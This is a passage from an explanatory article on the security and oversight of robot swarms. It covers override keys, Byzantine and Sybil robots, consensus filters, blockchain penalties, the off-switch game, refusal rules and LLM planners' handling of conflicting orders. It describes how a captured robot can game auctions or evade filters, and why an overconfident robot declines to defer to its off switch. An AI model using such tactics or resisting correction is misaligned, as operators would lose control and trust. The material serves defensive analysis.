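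The same three people could follow different rules for different commands. If any one of them could order a stop, someone who could do so would be reachable 99.9% of the time, but the chance that a thief could forge a stop would rise to 14.3%. Restarting the robots or changing their software could still require two keys. These rules would lead to more false stops but fewer failures to stop. That makes sense only where stopping is relatively safe, so a drone over a crowd would need a different rule.

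Approval also takes time, since two reachable people may still need several minutes to read and check a request. If both rely on the same misleading display, they may approve the same mistake.

### When one flaw opens every lock

The figures in the table depend heavily on thefts being independent, and shared software makes them less so. Suppose the three holders keep their keys on devices that run the same program. Each key still has a 5% chance of being stolen, but that total now includes a 2% chance that a thief finds a flaw in the program and takes all three keys at once. The rest of the risk comes from separate thefts, such as stolen laptops.

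The chance that a thief obtains at least two keys rises from 0.7% to about 2.3%. The chance of obtaining all three rises 160-fold, from 0.0125% to about 2%. Requiring the third signature now adds almost no security, but still reduces the owner's chance of sending a real override from 97.2% to 72.9%.

Adding a fourth holder with the same device would not help much either. Giving the holders different devices with different software would be better, though these cost more to maintain and may still share a component that nobody has noticed. The holders may also become unavailable at the same time, since one power cut could leave all three without a phone connection.

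The robots can also share a weakness, as Unitree's four models did. Exploiting that flaw required no approval from the owner, so even a perfect three-key system would not have protected the robots. Extra signatures help only if every route to the motors requires them.

### Recovering a robot without an override

An attacker can exploit an override channel by attacking its receiver, stealing its keys or deceiving its staff. The receiver has to listen for commands all the time, even if the operator uses the channel only once a year.

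Removing the channel would eliminate these weaknesses, and partly restricting it is sensible. Mayoral-Vilches advised Unitree owners to switch off Bluetooth and connect their robots only to isolated Wi-Fi networks. A warehouse can manage with few remote commands because a worker can walk over to a faulty robot and press a button. Nobody can do that for a drone in flight or one of NASA's planned Moon rovers. If such a machine pursues a bad goal and accepts no outside command, its owner can only wait for it to run out of power, or destroy it.

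An ordinary override does not guarantee recovery either. The hidden software that Makris described could block updates, and the attack on the Vision 60 could shut out its operator. In both cases the owner would lose the channel when it was most needed. A recovery channel should therefore run on a small separate computer with its own key, out of reach of the robot's main software. Its commands could be limited to putting the robot into a safe state and restoring a trusted copy of its software. A hijacker who captured this channel could stop the robots at a bad moment but could not steer them.

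Restoring old software restores its flaws, so a recovered robot could catch the same infection from its neighbours within minutes. The owner would have to keep it out of radio range of the others, or turn off its Bluetooth, until its software was updated. Until then, the other robots would also have to ignore its messages, since a hijacked robot can still bid for tasks.

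## Dishonest robots inside a negotiating swarm

An intruder who captures one robot in a negotiating swarm gains a member's say in every decision, even though there is no central controller to seize. The captured robot can bid falsely for tasks, vote repeatedly or tell different neighbours different things. It signs its messages with a genuine key, so authentication does not expose it.

Engineers call a robot Byzantine if it sends false or inconsistent messages, through fault or malice. In *Robot swarms neutralize harmful Byzantine robots using a blockchain-based token economy*, Strobel, Pacheco and Dorigo (2023) mention trivial causes such as wheels that spin on one spot and a loose screw that leaves a floor sensor at the wrong height. Either fault makes the robot keep reporting a wrong value, as a hijacked robot might.

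### A robot that wins every auction

In a CBBA auction, the robots accept each bid without checking whether it is honest. Suppose four robots share 12 tasks, honest bids never exceed 100, and a captured robot bids 1,000 for every task. The other three see the higher bids, release their tasks and stand idle, while the captured robot does nothing. The auction still meets its guarantees, because every task has exactly one winner and the total of 12,000 points is the best available according to the bids.

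The idle robots cannot easily take the tasks back. *Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication* (2026) describes a single-task algorithm related to CBBA in which a message that releases a task cannot erase a stronger claim. This rule keeps outdated messages from undoing a valid award, but it would also protect a false bid.

The team could cap each robot at three tasks and ignore any further claims. The captured robot would then claim the three most important tasks, and the team would lose those three instead of all 12.

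A stronger check is whether a robot finishes the tasks it wins. *Operational Reliability of Deadline-Constrained Task Assignment* (2025) uses hostile pickup-and-delivery routing as a stress test, and argues that task outcomes are a more robust way to judge a system whose members may not carry out their orders. A team could apply this by ignoring bids from any robot that misses three deadlines in a row. If an honest robot has an independent 10% chance of missing each deadline, it has only a 0.1% chance of missing any given three in a row. But the team loses three tasks before it reacts, and a hijacker can avoid triggering the rule by completing two easy jobs for every important one left undone.

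A dishonest robot could also exploit bid intercession. If the team does not check who sent a bid at the operator's priority level, a captured robot could replace its teammates' bids with tiny ones and drive them away from tasks. Requiring a signature that only the operator can produce would prevent this, but the robot could still lie in its own bids.

There is still little research on false bids. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey, cites work that found that multi-robot task allocation lacks both authentication and guarantees against Byzantine robots. *Trust-Aware Sequential Decision Making and Rollout Planning for Resilient Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) notes that earlier resilient allocation methods handle breakdowns but do not directly address adversaries who falsify the information used to assign tasks. The problems it addresses include robots that report false positions. False positions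 also mislead a central planner if it calculates scores from the positions that robots report.

### Why three robots cannot expose one liar

A robot that tells everyone the same lie at least leaves the team with a single story. Inconsistent lies can stop the honest robots from agreeing at all. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) set out this problem as a story about generals who surround a city and communicate only by messenger, some of them traitors. With unsigned messages, the loyal generals can be sure of agreeing only if more than two-thirds of all the generals are loyal. To withstand *f* traitors, a group therefore needs at least

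3*f* + 1 members

A swarm of ten can tolerate three traitors, and one of 24 can tolerate seven.

The smallest impossible case has three members. Lecture notes from Imperial College London present it as two situations that one member cannot tell apart. In a robot version, A orders B and C either to enter a tunnel or to retreat, and B and C then compare what they heard. Honest receivers must do the same thing, and if A is honest, they must do what A ordered.

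B hears "enter" from A, but C reports that A said "retreat". If C is lying, B must enter. But A may be lying and may have given the two robots different orders. B receives the same messages in both cases, so it must enter in both. If A is the liar, however, C is honest and faces the same problem with the orders reversed. C heard "retreat" directly from A, so by the same reasoning it retreats, and the two honest robots split up.

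Adding a fourth robot, D, solves the problem. B, C and D each relay A's order to the other two and follow the majority of the three versions they receive. If C lies, B still has "enter" from A and D. If A lies by sending "enter" to B and C and "retreat" to D, all three receive two votes for "enter" and one for "retreat", so they enter together.

Signatures remove the need for the fourth robot. C can no longer invent a "retreat" order from A, because it cannot forge A's signature. If A signs two contradictory orders, B and C can show them to each other and fall back on a default they agreed on beforehand. Lamport and colleagues showed that if signed messages cannot be forged, the loyal members can agree however many traitors there are.

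Their result assumes that messages arrive and that everyone knows whose signature is whose. It also guarantees only that the honest robots agree, so if A signs one bad order and sends it to everybody, they will all follow it.

### Dropping the extremes

Many swarms need to agree on a number, such as a radiation level. The simplest method is for each robot to repeatedly average its value with its neighbours' values, as Walker and colleagues' swarm did with headings. Strobel, Castelló Ferrer and Dorigo (2020), in *Blockchain Technology Secures Robot Swarms*, point out that one robot that never changes its value will eventually pull all the others to that value.

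Suppose four honest robots report 0.58, 0.60, 0.61 and 0.62, and a fifth falsely reports 1.00. The average of all five reports is 0.682, compared with 0.6025 for the honest four. If every robot hears all the others, and the honest robots adopt the average each round while the fifth keeps reporting 1.00, the honest robots reach 0.746 after the second round and 0.957 after the tenth.

Dropping the highest and lowest reports before averaging leaves 0.60, 0.61 and 0.62, which average 0.61. The table shows how well this works against other lies.

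| False reports added to the four honest ones | Plain average | Average without the highest and lowest |
|---|---|---|
| One of 1.00 | 0.682 | 0.610 |
| One of 0.00 | 0.482 | 0.597 |
| Two of 1.00 | 0.735 | 0.708 |

With one dishonest robot, the filtered result stays between 0.597 and 0.610, whatever that robot reports. The filter removes only one dishonest robot, so it fails when there are two.

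In *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks* (2013), LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues analysed a version in which each robot does its own filtering. The designer chooses *F*, the number of liars to withstand. Each robot discards up to *F* of the values above its own and up to *F* of those below, then averages the rest with its own value. In the example with one false 1.00 and *F* = 1, the robot at 0.58 moves to 0.6025 and the other three to 0.61. When the method's conditions hold, the honest robots' values converge and stay within the range of their starting values.

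Those conditions concern who can hear whom. *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches for Analyzing the Resilience of Networked Control* (2022) gives an example of a network that fails despite having many links. Ten honest robots form two groups of five, and each robot hears its whole group and one robot in the other group. If one group starts at 0 and the other at 1, each robot hears a single value that differs from its own and discards it as a suspected lie, so the groups never agree.

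LeBlanc and colleagues therefore introduced a measure called robustness. A network is *r*-robust if, for any two separate groups of robots, at least one group contains a robot with at least *r* neighbours outside that group. *r-Robustness and (r,s)-Robustness of Circulant Graphs* (2017) states that a (2*F* + 1)-robust network is sufficient when no robot has more than *F* lying neighbours. If *F* is one, a robot in at least one of the groups must have at least three outside neighbours. One may be lying and the filter may discard another, but an honest value from outside still gets through.

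If the whole network has at most *F* liars and each tells all its neighbours the same thing, the exact requirement is (*F* + 1, *F* + 1)-robustness. This means that for any two non-overlapping groups of robots, either every robot in one of the groups has at least *F* + 1 neighbours outside its own group, or at least *F* + 1 robots across the two groups do.

Moving robots constantly make and break links, and checking the condition is slow. *Distributed Resilience-Aware Control in Multi-Robot Networks* (2025) attributes the slowness to the number of combinations. Each robot could be in the first group, the second or neither, so 20 robots can be arranged in about 3.5 billion ways.

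Filtering also works only when honest robots should give similar answers. If only one robot found a radiation leak, its teammates would discard its reading. In an auction, the highest bid normally comes from the robot best placed to do the job, so a filter that dropped that bid would penalise the robot for bidding honestly.

### Charging robots for their reports

A filter of this kind keeps no record of who lied, so a robot can send a false value in every round without penalty. A group at the Université Libre de Bruxelles has tried to penalize lying with a blockchain, a shared record of which every robot holds a copy. Robots sign their entries and group them into blocks. Each block contains a code calculated from the previous block, so altering an old entry invalidates every later block. The record also holds a smart contract, a program that all the robots run on the same data to get the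 same result.

In *Managing Byzantine Robots via Blockchain Technology in a Swarm Robotics Collective Decision* (2018), Strobel, Castelló Ferrer and Dorigo presented a proof of concept in which smart contracts identified and excluded dishonest robots. When such robots were present, the method clearly outperformed an existing collective decision method. Their 2020 paper compared a blockchain with plain averaging and filtering in simulation. It remained unclear whether large swarms of small, cheap robots could run the software.

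The 2023 experiments used up to 24 real robots and up to 120 simulated ones. The robots wandered over a floor of black and white tiles, sampled it once a second and had to agree on the share of white tiles, which was 25%. They could communicate only within 10 centimetres. In the main test, 0, 3, 6 or 9 of the 24 robots (up to 37.5%) always reported that the floor had no white tiles.

A robot paid 40 tokens to send an estimate. Once the contract had as many estimates as there were robots, it rejected those too far from the swarm's current estimate and averaged the rest. Robots whose estimates it accepted got their 40 tokens back, plus an equal share of the tokens forfeited by the others. If 13 of 16 estimates passed, the three rejected robots lost 120 tokens in total, and each of the 13 gained about 9.2.

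Every robot also received a basic income of 20 tokens, so that it could afford to start. The payments came at blocks 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. With a block every 15 seconds, the shortest interval allowed, a robot living on this income alone could afford its fourth report after 32 minutes but its fifth only after more than two hours. In ten-hour simulations, dishonest robots sent about five estimates each in the first hour, one in the second and almost none after that.

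With no dishonest robots, the median error was 0.6 percentage points, about the same as for a plain average. With nine, it stayed below 2.2 points, while the error of the plain average grew roughly in proportion to the number of dishonest robots. Nine reports of zero among 24 would lower an otherwise accurate average from 25% to 15.6%, an error of 9.4 points. The swarm took longer to settle when it contained more dishonest robots, because fewer valid estimates arrived. Random false reports gave similar results in simulation.

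The rule also hurt some honest robots. In one run, two of them sent poor estimates before they had seen much of the floor and earned substantially less than the others from then on.

The published rejection margin is hard to reconcile with these results. Strobel and colleagues state that the contract rejected estimates more than 20 points from the swarm's current one. But if nine liars had pulled the first average down to 15.6%, a report of zero would have been within that margin, and the contract would have kept accepting it. *Self-governed access control in open robot swarms using a blockchain-based DAO* (Zakir, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up co-written by all three researchers from the 2023 study, gives the earlier margin as 10 points. That fits better, since it would exclude the zeros and barely admit honest reports of 25%. With ten liars, however, the first average would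 be 14.6%, and accurate reports would be outside the 10-point margin too.

The blockchain's computing demands were modest. On eight real robots, it raised average processor use from 5.3% to 31.3%. Memory use was 24.7% without the blockchain; with the blockchain running, it rose from 35% to 40.5% over an hour. Ten hours with 120 simulated robots produced 73.6 megabytes of data, which would fit easily on the real robots' 16-gigabyte memory cards.

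Delay is a more serious drawback. Each new block comes at least 15 seconds after the last, and often later when robots are out of range of one another. That is fast enough for surveying a contaminated site, but too slow for preventing a collision between two robots, and it would also hurt an auction for urgent tasks. Strobel and colleagues suggest keeping time-critical decisions on the individual robots.

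### Liars who know the rule

Because every robot can read the smart contract, a dishonest one can learn the margin and stay inside it. Suppose the margin is 10 points and each liar always reports 9 points below the current estimate. If a quarter of the swarm lies and all robots report equally often, the estimate settles at 22% instead of 25%. If half the swarm lies, it settles at 16%, and the contract still rewards the liars.

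Strobel and colleagues expected such attacks to do limited damage because honest robots would be in the majority. The arithmetic supports this when the dishonest robots are a small, fixed minority. The researchers also proposed that each robot first submit a coded commitment to its estimate and reveal the estimate only after enough commitments had arrived, so that no robot could change its estimate based on the others'.

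A robot could also earn tokens honestly and spend them on lies later. Strobel and colleagues thought their system handled this well enough, since the robot would still have to keep its lies inside the margin. A related system in *Securing Federated Learning in Robot Swarms using Blockchain Technology* (2024) gives reason for doubt. Robots in that system paid tokens to help train a shared model. Dishonest robots that first submitted good work consistently earned more tokens than the honest ones, especially when there were three or more dishonest robots, and could then take control of the process.

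All of these defences also fail if the attacker controls enough of the swarm. In the 2023 system, the robots took turns adding blocks, and each of the 24 robots could add at most one block in every 13. An attacker with more than half of the robots could therefore decide what the record contained.

### One robot with many names

An attacker may be able to gain votes without capturing more robots. Even if a team counts only one vote per name, a robot can invent extra names, which is known as a Sybil attack. In a team of six, one dishonest robot with five votes ties its five honest teammates, and with six it outvotes them. It can also defeat a filter set for one liar by reporting under two names. The 3*f* + 1 bound doesn't protect the team either, because each invented member counts as another traitor.

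Tokens help only if a robot cannot get more of them by adding names. If every name received the basic income, a robot with ten names would have enough tokens for ten times as many false reports. The 2023 experiments avoided this with a fixed list of members. Before each run, a separate computer checked which robots were switched on, wrote the list into the first block, and then took no further part.

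That computer was briefly a central authority. An attacker who captured it before the start could have listed robots that did not exist, and no later vote or payment would have exposed them. Adding a replacement robot halfway through a mission also requires some way to change the list, and whoever controls that process can admit dishonest members. Controlled membership therefore brings back a central authority, which decides who takes part instead of what each robot does.

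Strobel and colleagues suggested that existing members could vouch for newcomers by lending them tokens, which the lenders would lose if the newcomer lied. This would spread the power to admit robots across the team, but captured members could vouch for invented newcomers until their tokens ran out.

Robots can also judge whether nearby robots are legitimate from physical properties of the radio channel, separately from the content of the messages (Ballotta, Vékássy and colleagues, 2025, *Confidence Boosts Trust-Based Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Robot Systems*). These indications are uncertain, so each robot also weighs how confident it is in them. The paper proves that the legitimate robots can coordinate despite any number of malicious ones, under assumptions it describes as mild. The designer still has to choose between faster action and coordination closer to the optimum.

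### Letting the swarm expel its members

Zakir and colleagues tried to run an open swarm, which robots can join or leave during a mission, without a gatekeeper. Each voting robot privately judges which members look dishonest and submits a list of them. After five blocks, the smart contract removes any robot named on at least half of the lists. Because each robot uses its own detection method, a dishonest robot cannot learn one shared rule and lie just within its limits.

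Dishonest robots can also use the power of removal, by voting against honest ones. Newcomers therefore have to contribute a set number of valid estimates before they may vote. Zakir and colleagues compared requirements of one and ten estimates, running ten simulations for each combination of settings.

The hardest test began with 12 honest robots. Two dishonest robots joined after 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 minutes, and two more joined after each removal. When newcomers needed only one valid estimate to gain a vote, they soon voted out the honest robots. The dishonest share reached 100% in some cases, and the blockchain could stall because too few of the original members remained to add blocks. When newcomers needed ten valid estimates, the dishonest share still rose as high as 80%, but most of those robots could not yet vote. The share fell below a third in the last 15 minutes, after the experimenters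 had stopped adding dishonest robots. Recovery would be harder against an attacker who kept adding them.

In another test, each newcomer had an even chance of being dishonest. With the longer probation, the swarm almost doubled in size and removed nearly all the liars that stayed close to the average. It also expelled many honest robots, partly because the tiles lay in clusters and honest readings varied widely. Trials with eight real robots resembled the simulations, but each setting had only one run.

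The experiments only partly solve the problem of invented names. Zakir and colleagues rely on slow admission to prevent Sybil attacks, but in their tests the experimenters controlled how quickly robots arrived. Outside a laboratory, something else would have to enforce that limit. If one attacker invented 90 of 100 applicants, random admission at any speed would let in mostly false members. A patient attacker could also supply ten valid estimates under each name before starting to lie, which neither kind of dishonest robot in the tests did.

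The robots could not change the rules either, since the designers had fixed the length of probation and the share of votes needed for removal. Zakir and colleagues propose that people vote on such rules in future, along with the conditions for an emergency pause, while the robots handle individual removals. They have not tested this form of hybrid control. The people's votes would also need protection from theft and forgery, because an attacker who could lower the threshold for removal could have the honest robots expelled without capturing any of them.

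## The off-switch game and rules for refusing a command

An order can be genuine and come from the right person but still be a mistake, so a robot's designer has to decide whether the robot should ever disobey its operator. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies this choice in its simplest form, with one robot, one human and an off switch. Its mathematical model gives the conditions under which a robot built to serve the human has reason to leave the switch working.

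### Act, switch off or ask

The robot is considering an action whose value to the human is *U*. It aims to maximize *U* but is unsure what *U* is. It can act at once and bypass the human, for example by disabling the off switch. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can announce the action and let the human decide whether to allow it or press the switch.

Suppose a rescue robot is about to clear some rubble. Its model gives a 70% chance that clearing it frees a survivor, worth +10, and a 30% chance that it brings down part of the roof, worth −20. The operator can see the roof and knows which will happen.

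| Robot's choice | Rubble is safe to clear (70%) | Roof would fall (30%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 10 | −20 | 1 |
| Switch off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Let the human decide | 10 | 0 | 7 |

A perfect judge allows every action with a positive value and stops every action with a negative one, so the result is always the larger of *U* and 0. Letting the human decide is therefore worth

E[max(*U*, 0)]

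where E stands for the average over the robot's probabilities. The larger of *U* and 0 is never below *U* and never below 0, so its average cannot be below the value of acting or of switching off. Deferring is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. If the robot were certain that the rubble was safe, acting and deferring would both be worth 10, and it would have no reason to prefer either.

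The argument works only if the robot treats the human's decision as evidence about the action. If the switch shut the robot down at random half the time, whether or not the roof was sound, waiting would be worth 0.5, which is less than acting.

### Mistakes, attackers and delay

Human judges are not perfect. The example can be extended, again as an illustration, to an operator who makes the wrong decision with probability *e*. The operator then allows a safe action only some of the time and occasionally allows a disastrous one, so deferring is worth

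7(1 − *e*) − 6*e* = 7 − 13*e*

Deferring beats acting, which is worth 1, only if *e* is below 6/13, or about 46%. If the operator is wrong one time in ten, deferring is still worth 5.7.

The limit is much stricter for a more confident robot. If the robot were 99% sure the rubble was safe, acting would be worth 9.7 and deferring 9.9 − 10.1*e*, so it would defer only to an operator who was wrong less than 2% of the time. Refusing to defer is sometimes sensible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer its passenger an off switch.

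In their own model of a fallible human, mistakes are rarer when more is at stake. If the robot's belief about *U* follows a bell curve with mean *μ* and variance *σ*², the gain from deferring over the better alternative is

*σ*² · *s* − |*μ*| · *c*

Here *c* is the chance that the human overrules the robot's best guess, and *s* measures how much more likely the human is to allow an action as its value rises. The first term is the benefit of informed corrections, and the second is what the robot would lose if the corrections were arbitrary. The benefit grows with the robot's uncertainty and shrinks as the human becomes more erratic.

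An attacker can have the same effect as a careless operator. If the operator is perfect but an intruder on the command channel reverses each decision with probability *e*, deferring is again worth 7 − 13*e*. If the operator errs 10% of the time and the intruder independently reverses 10% of decisions, the robot receives the wrong answer 18% of the time, and deferring is worth 4.66. An intruder with full control could turn every answer into "go", leaving the robot no better off than without a switch, or reverse every answer, making deferring worth −6.

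If waiting lowers the payoff by *d* points, deferring is worth 7 − 13*e* − *d*. With an operator who errs 10% of the time, the robot should wait only if the delay loses fewer than 4.7 points. If each second loses half a point, the robot can wait just over nine seconds. That may be enough time for an operator to inspect a roof, but it uses up much of the warning time before a mid-air collision.

### Inferring what the human wants

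The off-switch game has a single decision. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, considered a robot that receives a series of orders and can learn from them. Each possible action has features, such as its speed and its risk, and its value is a weighted sum of them:

value of an action = Σ *θ* · *φ*

The *φ* are the features and the *θ* are the weights the human gives them. The human knows the weights, but the robot has to estimate them from the human's orders. If the human has sent the robot by the safe route nine times and then orders it through a flooded passage, the order may be a mistake. A blindly obedient robot would enter the passage, while one that relied on its estimate of the weights might take the safe route again.

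Milli and colleagues proved that the best such robot never does worse on average than one that always obeys, provided its model is right. It does better unless the human always gives the best possible order, but it must sometimes disobey to do so. In simulations with ten actions and ten features, the robot obeyed less as it learned, until it followed only optimal orders. When the human's orders were less reliable, the robot had more room to improve on them but took longer to learn.

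If the robot's list of features is incomplete, it disobeys too often and can do worse than a robot that simply follows orders. If the ground robot in Guillet and colleagues' earthquake example had no feature for electrical danger, it could treat repeated orders to keep away from the fallen power line as errors and drive towards it.

Irrelevant extra features did much less harm. They made the robot more obedient than it needed to be, but it still did better than a blindly obedient one. A wrong estimate of how often the human errs does no harm to a robot that picks the weights that make the orders it has received most probable, because its actions are the same whatever error rate it assumes. The theoretically optimal robot's actions can change with the assumed error rate.

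### Confidence in a wrong model

A robot that is confident in a wrong model will not defer, because it calculates that the human has little to add. For example, if the rescue robot puts the chance that the rubble is safe at 99% when the true figure is 70%, it may not defer to an operator who errs 5% of the time.

| Choice | Value by the robot's model | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 9.70 | 1.00 |
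| Let the human decide | 9.40 | 6.35 |

The robot acts, expecting to gain 0.3 points, and loses more than five. This objection is serious, because people most need an off switch when a robot is confidently wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that an overconfident robot will be hard to correct. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for humans with limited rationality, in which case the robot leaves its switch alone only if it is uncertain.

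One reply is to build robots whose uncertainty matches the evidence. Exaggerating their uncertainty would make them defer more but also be less useful. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, robots that were more uncertain than the evidence justified produced less value, and the loss grew with the number of actions they could choose from.

Milli and colleagues suggest that designers include too many features rather than too few, and make the robot obey every order for an initial period while it tests its model. A robot that uses the most probable weights should nearly always agree with a human's first order, since some set of weights usually makes that order the best choice. If the robot often finds no such weights, its model is probably missing something, and it should keep obeying. In simulations with ten orders of initial obedience, this check improved the results of robots with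 missing features and did not worsen the results of the others after those ten orders.

The check can only detect a gap that affects the early orders. Ten daytime deliveries in a hospital would not reveal that staff want the corridors quiet at night. A designer can also remove the stop command from the robot's calculation by adding a circuit that cuts power to the motors. This gives up the game's main attraction, a robot that accepts correction because correction serves its goal, but the circuit works even when the robot's model is wrong.

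### Five conditions for accepting an order

A robot can refuse without estimating anyone's preferences. *Sorry, I Can't Do That* (Briggs and Scheutz, 2015) lists five conditions that must hold before a robot accepts an order. The examples in the table illustrate these conditions for a rescue team.

| Condition | Question for the robot | An order it may reject |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Do I know how to do it? | Seal a gas leak, when it has no program for this |
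| Capacity | Am I physically able to do it? | Lift a beam with a broken gripper |
| Priority and timing | Can I do it right now? | Map a tunnel while it is carrying a casualty |
| Social role | Does this person's role oblige me to do it? | Abandon the search because a passer-by says so |
| Permissibility | Would it break a rule of conduct? | Drive down a passage where a medic is kneeling |

Briggs and Scheutz programmed two levels of authority into a robot. A supervisor can give ordinary orders, but some orders are reserved for an administrator. The robot adopts a goal if someone's role obliges it to and no rule permits it to refuse. In the demonstration, the only rule permitting refusal concerned orders that might harm someone, including the robot.

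A small humanoid robot stood at the edge of a surface, and a person told it to walk forward. Its sonar detected no support ahead, so it refused and gave that reason. When the person repeated the order, the robot replied that walking would be unsafe. After the person promised to catch it, the robot accepted the next order to walk. In other demonstrations, the robot encountered an obstacle or a speaker who lacked the necessary authority.

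When a robot gives its reason for refusing, the person can correct its information but could also deceive it. The published rules allow an exception to the safety rule but include no test of whether the person can catch the robot, so a false assurance could work as well as a true one. Briggs, Williams and colleagues (2021) argue that how a robot phrases its refusal also matters.

The harm rule is also very broad. Almost any movement in a collapsed tunnel might hurt someone, so a rescue robot that applied the rule literally would refuse most useful orders. It would need to weigh the risk against the purpose of the order, which again requires it to estimate values.

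### When a takeover is worth its cost

An operator who takes over a robot has to break off other work, and the change of control itself carries risks. *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026) accounts for both problems in a model called Flip-Team, where either the human or the automation has control at each moment. Let *D* be the future cost that human control would save, *h* the human's takeover cost, and *a* the automation's handover cost. If the automation has not asked for help, the human overrides it only with probability *p*.

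| Option while the automation has control | Expected net saving |
|---|---|
| Leave it in control | 0 |
| Human override | *pD* − *h* |
| Agreed handover | *D* − *h* − *a* |

An override is the best option when *D* lies between *h*/*p* and *a*/(1 − *p*). Below that range the saving does not justify the effort, and above it a certain handover is worth the extra cost. The range exists only if

*p* ≥ *h* / (*h* + *a*)

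In the published test, *h* was 0.3 and *a* was 0.2, so the threshold was 0.6. When *p* is 0.7, an override is best if human control would save between about 0.43 and 0.67. When *p* is 0.4, an override is never the best option, and the automation should either keep control or arrange a handover.

Banik and Hovakimyan simulated a drone descending to a target height. The simulated human corrected errors faster than the automation but at a higher cost. Flip-Team's total cost was 40.5, which is 6% below the 43.2 under constant human control and 11% below the 45.6 under constant automation. However, Banik and Hovakimyan report savings of 35% and 47% in their conclusion. A simple rule that called in the human whenever the drone was too far from its target had the highest cost, 55.3, so switching at the wrong times can be worse than never switching.

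No people took part, and the program knew *p* in advance. Real operators vary a great deal, and Cummings and colleagues found that most of their participants did not reliably respond to prompts. Banik and Hovakimyan propose estimating *p* from an operator's past interventions and alerting the operator when *p* is too low. But *p* measures only how often an operator intervenes, not how good the operator's judgement is.

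### Several people, one robot

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left the case of a second human to future work, but many robots have more than one supervisor. Two people who share a goal can still disagree about the facts. The next table uses the rubble example again and assumes, for illustration, that each supervisor is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the other. In the second column, the loss from a falling roof is 100 instead of 20.

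| Rule | Value if a falling roof costs 20 | Value if it costs 100 |
|---|---|---|
| One supervisor decides | 5.70 | 3.30 |
| Either of two can stop the robot | 5.61 | 5.37 |
| Both must agree to stop it | 5.79 | 1.23 |

The rules perform almost equally well when the loss is smaller, though requiring agreement is slightly better because it prevents needless stops. Letting either person stop the robot is clearly best when the loss is larger.

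People with different goals may also misrepresent what they want. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues consider a robot that tries to maximise the total benefit to several humans in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (2020). Suppose medic A values a search of the east gallery at 6 and the west at 5, while medic B values them at 2 and 4. The robot should go west, for a total of 9 instead of 8. If A claims that the east is worth 10, the robot goes east, and A gains 1 point while B loses 2. Impossibility theorems from voting theory suggest that such misreporting is hard to rule out.

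Fickinger and colleagues therefore examine games in which the humans act first and the robot learns from what they do. To lie convincingly, medic A would then have to spend time in the east gallery. A follow-up, also called *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020), shows that people's work reveals their preferences if they earn a large enough share of the rewards themselves. This condition is not met when the robots do nearly everything.

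Ranking people by role settles some conflicts between orders, but not those between people of equal rank. Under Briggs and Scheutz's rules, an order from one person with the right role is enough to oblige the robot, so two supervisors who gave opposite orders would oblige it to follow both. The published rules don't specify which order prevails.

In a negotiating team, requests also come from other robots. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) argues that robots should coordinate within arrangements their users have approved, and refer changes to their roles or commitments back to those users. Otherwise, a series of small requests between devices could redirect their work towards purposes nobody had authorised. Asking users about every exchange of tasks would create a queue like the one that held up Waymo's cars, so they would have to approve types of exchange in advance.

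### Stopping one of two carriers

The off-switch game gives switching off a value of 0, which is wrong for a robot whose partner depends on it. If two robots are carrying a steel beam down a ramp and the operator stops only the front one, the rear one may keep pushing, or take more weight than it can hold, and drop the beam.

The rubble figures can illustrate the effect. Continuing is worth +10 with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3, but stopping one robot alone drops the beam, which is worth −30. An operator who judges the route perfectly and doesn't know about the drop makes deferring worth

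0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 30 = −2

That is worse than ignoring the operator. An operator who did know would never press the switch, because −20 is better than −30, so the switch would be useless. If the robots could instead stop together and lower the beam, with a payoff of −1, deferring would be worth 6.7.

The two robots therefore need a shared safe state. A stop order to either one should make both hold still while supporting the load, then put it down. The front robot would still be obeying the order, but in a way that protects its partner and anyone below. If the radio link between them failed, each could use force sensors in its arms to detect that the other had stopped.

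A worker pinned under the front robot may need it to stop at once, even if the beam falls. The operator therefore needs two commands, one for a controlled stop and one that cuts the power. Before choosing, the operator has to know which robots are sharing a load. Linking two robots so that stopping one stops the other lets a captured robot halt its partner, so the link should last only while they are carrying something together.

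Robots can also depend on each other without touching, as the two aircraft at Überlingen did.

### Robots run by language models

Robots that use large language models to plan their work do not follow explicit rules such as Briggs and Scheutz's, so researchers have to measure how they treat orders. In *Structured Authority Injection*, Tran, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had nine models allocate tasks in simulated robot teams. The operator enters an override through a form, and software places it at the top of every later prompt, where the planner can read it but not change it. Physical and operational limits outrank changes of priority, which outrank advice on strategy. Some strategy orders expire after a set number of planning rounds, which partly solves the problem of outdated commands.

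The effects varied widely between models. When an urgent task appeared partway through a mission, overrides improved the results of six models, made no difference to one and made the results of two much worse. In a scenario with loads that needed at least three robots each, two models went from complete failure to complete success, three got worse and four did not change. Each combination had only five runs, and most of the models dated from 2024 or 2025. The models in the comparison condition received no operator guidance, so the study does not establish that a structured override works better than an ordinary written message. The study also assumes a single trusted supervisor, and Tran and colleagues note that several operators would need a separate way to settle conflicts.

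Models also differ in which of two conflicting instructions they follow. *Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 14 models without robots. When both instructions were in one message, the models followed the first between 72% and 95% of the time. When the instructions were in separate messages, they followed the first between 23% and 63% of the time. When a later instruction conflicted with a policy in the opening system message, where developers usually put standing rules, one family of models followed the later instruction in most cases and another followed the policy in most cases. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026), a review, reports that assistants serving several people may follow the person with less authority. In a team that mixes models, robots given the same two conflicting orders could therefore follow different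 ones.

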